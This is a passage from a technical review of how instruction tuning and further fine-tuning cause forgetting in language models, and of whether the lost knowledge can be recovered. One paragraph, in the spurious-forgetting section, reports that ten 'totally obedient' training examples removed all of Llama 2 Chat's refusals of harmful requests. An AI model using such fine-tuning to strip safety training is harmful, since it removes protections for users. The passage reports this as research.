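Forgetting in the 32B model was highest in culture and knowledge, and higher in both than in the 3B model. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3 points in culture and 20.6 in knowledge. These figures don't necessarily show that instruction tuning erases facts about the world, because the names of the groups are misleading. "Culture" consists of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on whether statements about sport are plausible and one on recommending films. "Knowledge" includes two small parts of MMLU, but also object counting and reading comprehension. Harmon and colleagues formed the groups partly by putting together tests with similar forgetting, which may explain why object counting is in the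 knowledge group.

Most of the factual questions are in liberal arts and in science and technology, which cover MMLU subjects such as history, law, anatomy and astronomy. The 32B model forgot only about 5 points in these categories. Its estimated knowledge fell from 81.9 to 80.9 percent in liberal arts and rose from 69.7 to 76.5 percent in science and technology.

Differences in prompting make even these figures hard to interpret. The base models saw worked examples that taught them the answer format, while the tuned models received only instructions. In the sports and film tasks, examples also show what counts as a good answer, so the tuned models may have done worse there because they saw none. On MMLU, only the tuned models reasoned step by step before answering, so some of the backward transfer, especially in mathematics, could come from the reasoning rather than the tuning.

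The final paper describes its methods and findings more carefully than the preprint. In the preprint, Harmon and colleagues (2025) wrote that all models received a prompt without examples, but also that base models received examples to teach the format. The final version assigns one kind of prompt to each kind of model. The preprint also used the term "moderate" forgetting without a threshold, while the final version defines it as 10 to 20 points. By that definition, all four Qwen2.5 totals are low and Llama's is barely moderate. The preprint concluded that further training "does not automatically erode pre-training knowledge", whereas the final paper concludes that catastrophic forgetting is not universal.

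More intensive training did not always cause more forgetting. QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 both started from the Qwen2.5 32B base model and were trained to write long chains of reasoning. They forgot slightly less than the ordinary instruction-tuned version (5.4 and 6.0 points) and gained more. Models trained on a narrower range of data did worse. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning about code forgot 17.7 points relative to the tuned model it started from. Part of that drop came from answer formatting, since such models often put their answers inside Python code or wrote a number where the test expected a letter.

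### Training tuned models again

Companies often train a finished chat model further for their own field. In *CapTrack* (March 2026), Thede, Winzeck and colleagues measured what such models lose. They trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data mixed with general data. All seven had already been instruction-tuned, so the results describe the effect of further training, not of a base model's first instruction tuning.

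They compared two methods. One was further instruction tuning on 60,000 examples. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. CapTrack sorts the abilities it measures into three groups:

- CAN covers what a model can do with an ideal prompt, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
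- WILL covers what it does by default, such as refusing requests or writing long answers.
- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, including output formats, tool use and conversations with several turns.

The measures come from 28 existing benchmarks. Thede and colleagues report each change relative to the model's own starting score, so a fall from 50 to 45 percent counts as a 10 percent drop. On average across the measures, instruction tuning lowered scores by 12.7 percent and DPO by 2.4 percent. When they repeated DPO under matched training conditions, the drop was still only 2.7 percent.

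The next table shows some of the changes after instruction tuning on legal data, averaged over the sizes in each family.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

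The largest changes were in style. The decline in knowledge and skills came mostly from mathematics and programming tests, so recall of facts declined less than the first row suggests. Some changes that CapTrack counts as forgetting may not be losses. For example, some users would prefer shorter answers with fewer bullet points. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that whether a change is harmful can depend on the application.

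Other declines are harder to dismiss. The Llama models' scores fell by up to 29.4 percent on tests in several languages and by 16.6 percent on keeping track of a conversation. A developer who checked only the usual benchmarks could miss such declines. For example, after training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4 percent higher on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7 percent higher on IFEval, but 16.4 percent lower on the multilingual tests.

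DPO after instruction tuning reversed part of the decline. In the Llama models, the drop in instruction following shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 percent, and coverage rose to 4.8 percent above its original level. Such a rapid recovery suggests that much of the initial decline was a change in behaviour.

CapTrack shows no consistent benefit from model size, unlike the Qwen2.5 results. This may be because Thede and colleagues used one fixed training configuration for every model, while the developers of Qwen2.5 could adjust theirs to each size. Replacing the legal data with the more general Tülu 3 did not reliably reduce the drift, so specialised subject matter was not the main cause.

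Both studies also tested weight averaging. In CapTrack, moving a model back towards its old weights reduced forgetting but also undid some of what it had learned about law. Harmon and colleagues found that averaging worked only when the weights had changed very little. For OpenThinker-7B, the size of the change was 1.8 percent of the size of the starting weights, and one of the averages slightly improved the overall score. For OpenThinker3-7B, it was about 20 percent, and the averaged model often repeated the same words without reaching an answer. Averaging also failed for Qwen2.5-Coder, where the change was 87 percent. Others' good results with averaging may therefore depend on a small change in the weights.

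### Prompts that favour the base model

In some comparisons base models win by a wide margin, even at mathematics, where the Qwen2.5 models gained most from tuning. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested eight pairs with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They gave each model 20 attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. These are some of their results on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, in percent:

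| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 | 67.93 | 92.95 | 96.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

The tuned version of Llama 3 70B trailed its base model by almost 33 points without examples, but by only about 4 with eight examples. The tuned models could evidently solve most of the problems, so their low scores without examples do not mean that tuning removed the ability.

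The low scores are also implausible. With no examples in the prompt, tuned Kimi K2 solved fewer grade-school math problems than a tuned model with less than a thousandth of its parameters. The prompt or the scoring is much more likely to be the cause than poor arithmetic. Munjal and colleagues asked the tuned models to give their reasoning and answers in JSON, a structured data format. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then extracted their answers.

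The 20 attempts were not equivalent either. For base models, each attempt began with a different first token and then always took the most probable continuation, which produces 20 different solutions. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05. At that setting, a token half as probable as the best one has a relative chance of

$$0.5^{1/0.05} = 0.5^{20} \approx 0.000001$$

Most of a tuned model's attempts would therefore have been almost identical, so the comparison in effect gave the base model 20 tries and the tuned model little more than one. Munjal and colleagues wanted to see how much a base model could improve with better sampling, and left testing the same method on tuned models to future work.

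The result of a comparison can depend even on the software that grades the answers. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the tuned Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base model with one grader and 0.8 points below with another. In one of the cases checked by hand, both graders rejected the correct answer "C" because it lacked the brackets and formatting code of the reference answer.

Base models also scored higher in most comparisons on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, but at least one of those results looks unreliable. The base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, two unrelated models, have identical scores in six of seven categories, which suggests a copying error.

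Prompts can also exaggerate forgetting. When Harmon and colleagues gave base models trained on code a chat-style prompt without examples, the models appeared to have forgotten a great deal. Most of that apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included worked examples. A fair comparison would try several prompts on each model and compare their best results, since any single prompt may suit one model better.

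### Predicting what people do

The clearest disadvantage of tuned models is in predicting people's decisions in multi-round games, a task that ordinary benchmarks leave out. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, base models did this much better, even when both models had the same prompt format. Telling the models to act as an expert, a selfish player or an outside observer did not remove the gap. Across ten such prompts, the base model predicted better in 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

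The advantage depended on whether the players had already completed a round. In the first round of bargaining, tuned models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Tuned models also won 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the relevant knowledge survives tuning, arguing that if tuning had simply damaged the models, the tuned versions should have been worse everywhere. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because damage can be selective. CapTrack found large declines in multi-turn conversations but stable results elsewhere. A model that had become worse at using a long history would also do badly only in later rounds.

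They prefer an explanation based on the mathematics of RLHF. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before RLHF and $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. Training raises the probability of answers that people approve of and lowers the probability of the rest. Retaliation and bluffing are common in real games, but human raters may not reward them.

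For a choice between accepting and rejecting an offer, the formula multiplies the odds of accepting by a factor that depends on the difference in reward. Suppose the factor is 7.4 and the original model gave acceptance a probability of 0.2 in one situation and 0.4 in another. The new probabilities would be about 0.65 and 0.83. If the original model was right, both are far too high, but they are still in the right order.

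The experiment scored models by the correlation between their predictions and people's choices. If tuning had multiplied the odds by the same factor in every situation, the predictions would have kept their order and the correlation should have fallen only moderately. Shapira and colleagues measured large differences, so tuning must have changed the odds by different amounts in different situations. For instance, it might have raised the probability of cooperation most after an opponent has cheated, when real people are least likely to cooperate.

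The gap grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In contrast, forgetting on knowledge tests shrank with size in the Qwen2.5 models, so the two kinds of damage can change in opposite directions as models get larger.

*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that tuned models predicted human reading behaviour less well than base models with the same perplexity, so models that predict text equally well can differ in how closely their predictions resemble a reader's. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 matched the style of human English texts best overall.

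Tuning does not seem to harm a model's knowledge of facts about a population, which is a different ability from predicting individual behaviour. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested five pairs of base and tuned models on their knowledge of real-world statistical distributions. In every pair, the tuned model did at least as well overall as the base model, although some DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models did worse on individual tasks.

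### Undisclosed data and unmeasured losses

Comparing a released base model with its post-trained version shows the combined effect of everything the developer did between the two. Developers rarely publish the full data, so outsiders usually can't tell which step caused a change. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* could not isolate the effect of RLHF because the tuning data for the GPT, Llama 2 and Falcon models were unavailable. If the tuning data contained questions similar to those in a benchmark, some of the apparent backward transfer would be new learning or memorisation. Pretraining may also have included instruction data, in which case the comparison would miss part of that data's effect.

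Harmon and colleagues point out that a model that gives a wrong answer after tuning may still have the fact in its parameters but be less able to produce it.

We also learn little about pretraining loss from these comparisons, because they measure answers and decisions, not how well the models predict web pages. Li and colleagues did measure perplexity in base and RLHF models, but nobody has combined such measurements with question-by-question measurements of forgetting across a large set of released pairs. So we don't know whether the models whose loss rises most also forget the most answers.

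*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that a Llama model's accuracy on ARC-Easy was 82.2 percent both before and after tuning, but that its probabilities were concentrated on fewer options afterward.

The OLMo models would allow a better test because their pretraining text, tuning data and checkpoints from several stages are public. Researchers could measure the pretraining loss and count the changed answers at each stage, using the same prompts throughout, to see whether the two rise together and at which stage.

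## Tests of whether missing knowledge is erased or only harder to reach

When a tuned model gives a wrong answer to a question it used to get right, researchers can test whether the fact is still in its parameters by trying to recover the right answer. They have often recovered nearly everything that seemed lost after short fine-tuning, but some knowledge remained missing after longer training.

### What a recovery test can prove

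An experimenter can test whether a tuned model still has a fact by rewriting the prompt, training the model briefly on other questions, or restoring some of its parameters to their old values. If the right answer returns and the procedure could not have supplied it, the tuned model still had the fact. The right answer is rarely a lucky guess, since a random choice among 200 cities, for example, has a 1 in 200 chance of being correct.

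Speed of relearning is a weaker sign. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the code numbers of 800 medical terms (ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251). Beforehand, they sampled 50 answers per term and recorded whether any was right. The model took an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn the codes it had produced at least once, and 11.4 to learn the others. It also learned codes that are common in the medical literature faster, but having produced a code beforehand predicted faster learning even after adjusting for this. Fast relearning therefore suggests that the model already held a trace of the fact.

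A failed attempt to recover knowledge is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the experimenter may have chosen the wrong prompt or trained too briefly. A partial recovery doesn't settle whether the remaining knowledge was erased or is only harder to reach. Moving parameters back toward their base-model values also brings back information stored in those values, so a recovery by this method shows that someone with a copy of the base model can repair the damage, but not that the tuned model still held the facts.

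### Changing only the prompt

Changing the prompt does not change a model's parameters, so any ability that a new prompt restores must have survived tuning. For example, the supervised version of InstructGPT scored low on DROP, but adding worked examples to the prompt brought its score back to GPT-3's level.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) propose in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that a model infers the task from the prompt and then applies the matching ability, and that fine-tuning makes it infer the fine-tuning task too readily. Rewording prompts to look unlike the fine-tuning data restored old behaviour. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

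If an ideal model starts out predicting a long web page as if it were a chat, its predictions soon adjust to the text, so the error adds little to the loss. A short question provides far less text for that adjustment. Implicit task inference therefore explains wrong answers better than it explains a higher pretraining loss.

### Retraining on other facts

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented people so that they knew exactly which facts their model had seen. They pretrained the model on statements about 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people, and after that, questions about 20,000 new people.

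Within 150 of the 62,500 training steps on the new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. Zheng and colleagues then took checkpoints from throughout training, retrained each on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the tested half was close to 100 percent for the checkpoint at step 150 and still 96 percent for the last one. The model could learn how to answer from the retraining questions, but they did not contain the answers to the tested ones.

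Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and say the model had lost "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. If anything, their scoring makes the result stronger, because the recovered answers had to match in full, whereas the 10 percent figure counts only the first token. But the recovery took a lot of data, since half of the old questions is about 300,000.

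A failed attempt to recover knowledge can be misleading. In the same model, Zheng and colleagues subtracted part of the weight change that the new task had caused. Among the versions that still answered over 99 percent of the new questions correctly, the best got 22.6 percent of the old ones right. By that test alone, most of the old facts would have seemed erased, but retraining recovered 96 percent.

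They trace the damage largely to the lowest layers, where most of the later weight changes were nearly at right angles to the earlier ones. For a single linear layer with output $Y = WX$, suppose that the change $\Delta W$ satisfies $W^{\top}\Delta W = 0$. Then

$$Y^{\top}\Delta Y = X^{\top}W^{\top}\Delta W X = 0$$

The change in the output is perpendicular to every old output, so the old signal is still present with something added. Later layers were trained on the old signal alone and may process the sum incorrectly. In real layers, the change is only roughly perpendicular. Freezing the lowest layers during the new task raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 percent, which supports the explanation, though much of the drop remained. A follow-up, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), proposes that task alignment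 affects only the first few tokens of an answer, which would make it easy to break and repair.

Zheng and colleagues report a similar reversal in safety training. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that present it as a totally obedient assistant cut its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100 percent to zero. Training it on ten refusals then raised the rate to about 99 percent. A base model with no safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples, so this recovery is weaker evidence that the ability was still stored than the recovery of 96 percent of the invented facts.

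### Returning an instruction-tuned model to web text

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, ran the recovery test most relevant to pretraining loss. They tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B for ten epochs on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. They then trained the tuned models on as many tokens of ordinary web text as one epoch of Alpaca contains. To avoid teaching the models anything new, they chose passages that a Llama model already predicted well.

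Perplexity on separate web passages rose throughout instruction tuning. When training returned to web text, it fell back to about the base model's level, however long the tuning had lasted. MMLU and ARC scores recovered to the base model's level or above only when tuning had lasted no more than about four epochs for the 7B model, or about two for the 13B model.

Perplexity had risen in the early versions even though the knowledge was still recoverable. In the late versions, retraining brought perplexity back down, but the scores did not recover. This is good evidence that pretraining loss does not measure how many facts a model retains.

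The lasting losses were small, with the 7B model's MMLU scores all between roughly 41 and 47 percent. One pass through web text may be too little to bring back every fact that survived, so the lasting decline is an upper limit on what the tuning erased. Zhang and colleagues suspect that overconfidence and memorisation of the Alpaca answers caused the decline, because both increased over the same period, but they didn't vary either one to test this. Tibrewal and colleagues tuned for two epochs, which would fall in the recoverable stage for Llama 2 7B, but their models were far smaller and their tuning set was different.

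### Undoing part of the parameter change

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, restored the original values of some parameters instead of retraining. They sorted factual questions by how often the base model completed the fact correctly across many phrasings and samples. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,920 questions that the base model had never got right, and restored the original values of the parameters that had changed most. The table shows accuracy on questions about the fine-tuning topics and about other topics.

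| Parameters reset | Share of total change undone | Same topics (%) | Other topics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44.96 | 49.40 |
| 1% | 71% | 46.73 | 50.78 |
| 5% | 82% | 49.85 | 52.54 |
| 20% | 92% | 54.81 | 54.50 |
| 40% | 96% | 55.44 | 53.64 |
| 60% | 99% | 1.48 | 0.30 |

Undoing 92 percent of the change that fine-tuning had made to the parameters raised accuracy on the same topics by almost ten points. Most of that change was therefore unnecessary for answering these questions, and some of it lowered accuracy. When the training questions covered facts the base model already knew well, undoing part of the change raised accuracy by at most 3.4 points.

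The very low score in the last row, 1.48 percent, probably has little to do with knowledge. With 99 percent of the change undone, the model was almost the base model again, and the base model could complete many of these facts. Presumably the model had lost the habit of replying to a question with a short answer. A model can thus fail a factual test almost completely while most of the facts are in its parameters.

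Ye and colleagues showed that partly resetting a fine-tuned model to its original parameters can bring back much of the old accuracy and preserve the new question-answering behaviour. Because the reset needs the original parameters, it cannot show that the fine-tuned model alone still held the facts.

### A collapse that reverses by itself

Palit and colleagues found a case where the facts return without old data, new prompts or old parameters. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose attributes came from separate pools. They then trained it on 500 new people whose attributes all came from B's pool.

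Recall of the facts about group A fell to 12 percent, then partly recovered as training on the new people continued, even though nobody from group A appeared again. It later declined slowly. At the lowest point, the model still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's own pool for 86 percent of the facts, so its errors on those facts came only from ranking answers from the other pool higher.

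For example, suppose the right answer scores 8, the best wrong answer in its own pool scores 5, and the best answer in the other pool scores 4. If training adds 5 to every score in the other pool, that pool's best answer rises to 9, and the model gives that wrong answer. The right answer still beats the other answers in its own pool by at least 3 points, and subtracting the 5 from the other pool makes the model give the right answer again.

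To explain why training adds such a bonus to old facts, Palit and colleagues use a two-layer memory. It looks up each fact with a key, a vector that is partly shared by all facts and partly specific to one:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is the shared part, which in a language model might come from the common wording of the questions. The vector $e_i$ is particular to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. In high dimensions the specific parts barely overlap, so the product of any two keys is about $\alpha$. A training step on new fact $b$ with error $\delta_b$ moves the internal state of old fact $a$ by an amount proportional to

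$$-(k_b^{\top}k_a)\,\delta_b \approx -\alpha\,\delta_b$$

If the new answers all come from one pool, the errors share a direction and their effects add up, so every old fact shifts the same way. If the new answers come from both pools, the errors largely cancel and there is no sudden collapse.

The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length, so as the shared part grows, the part that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks. This doesn't affect performance on the new facts at first, because the model is still getting them wrong. Once it has learned their individual answers, the shrinkage worsens performance on them, and training reduces the shared part again. As a side effect, the model can recall the old facts again. Small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

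Replay affects the two processes differently. In the two-layer memory, repeating 16 of the 128 old facts during training raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17 to 50 percent, but raised their final recall only from 54 to 62 percent.

Palit and colleagues then tested a real pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, on 422 facts, of which it recalled 87 percent. They fine-tuned it on facts about either invented people or real products whose makers it could not name. The change to each weight matrix is itself a matrix, which can be split into a sum of simpler matrices that each act along a single direction. They removed the largest of these from the change to each of 112 weight matrices. The removed part typically made up about 15 percent of the change by squared size.

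| New facts | Training step | Old facts (%) | Old facts, direction removed (%) | New facts (%) | New facts, direction removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

By step 400, the edit restored about 65 percent of the lost recall in the first case and 75 percent in the second. Removing a random direction of the same size restored nothing. The edit also needs the original weights, but it doesn't need the old facts, because the direction is computed from the weight change alone.

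The edit seems to do more than rewind training, although the edited models recalled fewer of the new facts. For the real products, Palit and colleagues compared edited models with ordinary checkpoints that recalled just as many new facts. When both recalled 34 percent of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88 percent of the old ones, compared with 73 percent for the ordinary checkpoint.

With the real products, the old facts never recovered through training alone. Palit and colleagues think this is because the type of product is a clue to the type of maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training doesn't remove it. The two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and this part of the work used only one pretrained model.

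Fine-tuning raised OLMo's loss on a sample of ordinary text, and removing the one direction per matrix kept the loss close to its value before fine-tuning. Much of the rise therefore came from a shift that also made facts harder to reach without erasing them. The fine-tuning used documents that stated facts, not conversations, so this may not hold for instruction tuning.

### Asking the parent model to finish the job

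Another way to recover lost abilities is to keep the parent model, the version from before fine-tuning. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which reported the average drop of 33.2 points in general scores, the fine-tuned model answers the question first. The parent model then receives the question, that answer and an instruction to trust the answer unless it contains a concrete error, and writes the final reply.

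The researchers tried this with 19 pairs of models. The table gives average scores in percent for mathematics, programming and nutrition models. CoQA is a test made up of conversational questions about a passage.

| Models and test | Parent | Fine-tuned | Parent given the fine-tuned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: AIME 2024 problems | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics: following instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
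| Programming: LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Programming: CoQA | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Nutrition: replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

The combination keeps most of what each model does well. To measure this, the researchers compute a recovery rate:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{combined}} - \min(s_{\text{parent}},\, s_{\text{tuned}})}{|s_{\text{parent}} - s_{\text{tuned}}|}$$

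For CoQA this is (93.1 − 62.2)/(95.9 − 62.2), or about 92 percent. The name is misleading here because the fine-tuned model recovers nothing and still scores 62.2 on its own. The parent scores well because its parameters are unchanged, and it would do so even if fine-tuning had erased the ability completely from the fine-tuned model.

The method also works with models that have no common origin. When Gemini 3.5 Flash received nutrition estimates from a fine-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, its average error fell from 17.44 to 14.08, lower than either model's error alone. The improvement came from the models' complementary abilities, not from restoring knowledge that Gemini had forgotten.

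### Evidence that facts are lost

In the gene-term part of their study, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the code numbers of 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, and held back another 400. The model could already give the correct code for 43 of the 800 terms, 22 in the training set and 21 outside it. Over 20 epochs, it gave a wrong code at least once for 24 of the 43.

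The model was much more likely to start making errors on known facts if they were outside the training set. At any given time, it was about a tenth as likely to make its first error on a known fact in the training set as on one that was left out (hazard ratio 0.10, 95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.32). The protective effect is clear even with so few facts, but its size is uncertain. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used LoRA, so the original weight matrices never changed.

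A first error does not prove that a fact was erased. The count includes facts that the model got right again in the next epoch, and the researchers did not try to recover the others. The 50-sample test they used before training would be a good way to try. If a tuned model still produced the right seven-digit code in a few of 50 samples, the fact would be weakened but not gone. The facts were also unusually exposed to interference, because the model was learning hundreds of other codes in the same format.

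Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts is particularly harmful. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on mixtures of questions whose answers the models knew and questions whose answers they didn't. The models learned the unknown answers slowly, and as they learned them, they became more prone to hallucinate, that is, to state false answers with no basis in what they had learned. Filtering out the unknown examples substantially reduced the problem.

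Ye and colleagues found that training on unknown facts also impaired recall of well-known ones. After training on 1,920 unknown facts, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 83.5 percent of the questions it had known best, compared with 93.2 percent after the same amount of training on well-known facts. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 72.1 and 89.8 percent, so the larger model was no less affected.

A user would notice these losses of accuracy, but it is harder to say whether the facts are gone. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. The shared shift in Palit and colleagues' experiments would produce this effect, and their edit reversed most of it. After training on unknown facts, Ye and colleagues likewise recovered about ten points by resetting parameters.

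The better evidence for erasure is the loss of recall that remains after such repairs. In OLMo, recall with the edit was 70 to 79 percent by step 400, below the original 87 percent. In the two-layer memory, recall steadily declined for old facts whose answers came from the same pool as the new ones, and removing the shared shift barely helped. A better method might recover some of the remaining loss, but a plausible explanation for the slow decline is that each new fact partly overwrites the old facts most similar to it.

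### Comparing the insides of base and tuned models

Some researchers test whether tuning changes the parts of the network that produce answers, rather than trying to recover the answers themselves. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The model can continue with "basketball", as the prompt states, or with "soccer", the fact stored in its parameters.

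One study compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The base models followed a false statement in 65 to 87 percent of cases and the tuned models in 22 to 37 percent, so tuning had made the models rely more on stored facts. But when the false claim came in a longer passage with invented evidence, both versions accepted it at least 88 percent of the time.

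Pandere and colleagues then looked for the attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention part) that decide between the two answers. They ranked all the heads by influence and compared the top of each list using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of ten, sharing eight heads gives an index of 8/12, or 0.67, and sharing nine gives 9/11, or 0.82. The values for these prompts ranged from 0.54 to 0.82, depending on the model and the type of head, far above what two random lists would give.

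Connections between components overlapped less, at 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. These figures depend on how many connections one counts. Qwen's overlap was 0.67 for the top ten and 0.35 for the top thousand.

To test whether the heads cause the behaviour, Pandere and colleagues replaced the outputs of the five heads that most favoured the prompt with their average values. The share of prompts on which the model followed the false statement fell from 87 percent to about 4 percent in the Gemma base model, and from 37 percent to about 3 percent in the tuned version, a relative cut of more than 90 percent in each. The relative cuts in the base and tuned versions were 64 and 55 percent for Qwen, and 46 and 38 percent for Llama. Disabling random heads in the same part of the network had almost no effect.

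They conclude that tuning adjusts the strength of existing heads and doesn't build a new mechanism. Earlier studies they cite found much the same for other tasks. In one, fine-tuning strengthened the existing circuit for tracking objects in a text. In another, on arithmetic, the important components stayed the same while the connections between them changed.

Disabling part of a network can understate how much that part contributes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examined how four instruction-tuned models classify statements as true or false. One or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect in each model, and many other components normally counteracted them. If, for example, a neuron adds 5 points to the right verdict and a counterweight subtracts 2, the total is 3. Removing the neuron's signal also reduces the counterweight's effect to zero, so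 the total falls by only 3 even though the neuron supplied 5. Of 81 components downstream of these neurons, 52 behaved as counterweights. The base models showed the same response, which suggests that instruction tuning did not create it.

These results do not measure how many facts a tuned model has kept. The attention heads that Pandere and colleagues studied control whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory, and two models could have identical heads of this kind but store different facts. Comparing heads also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which may hold most of the facts. About 70 percent of the Llama and Qwen prompts were about which sport an athlete plays, and all the answers were single tokens, so the result may not hold for less familiar or more complicated facts.

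Similar internals don't guarantee usable knowledge either. In the small transformer of Palit and colleagues, the ranking of the old answers within their own pool was mostly intact when recall had fallen to 12 percent. An experimenter with access to the model's output scores could subtract the shared shift and recover the answers, but someone asking an ordinary question would have received a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten.
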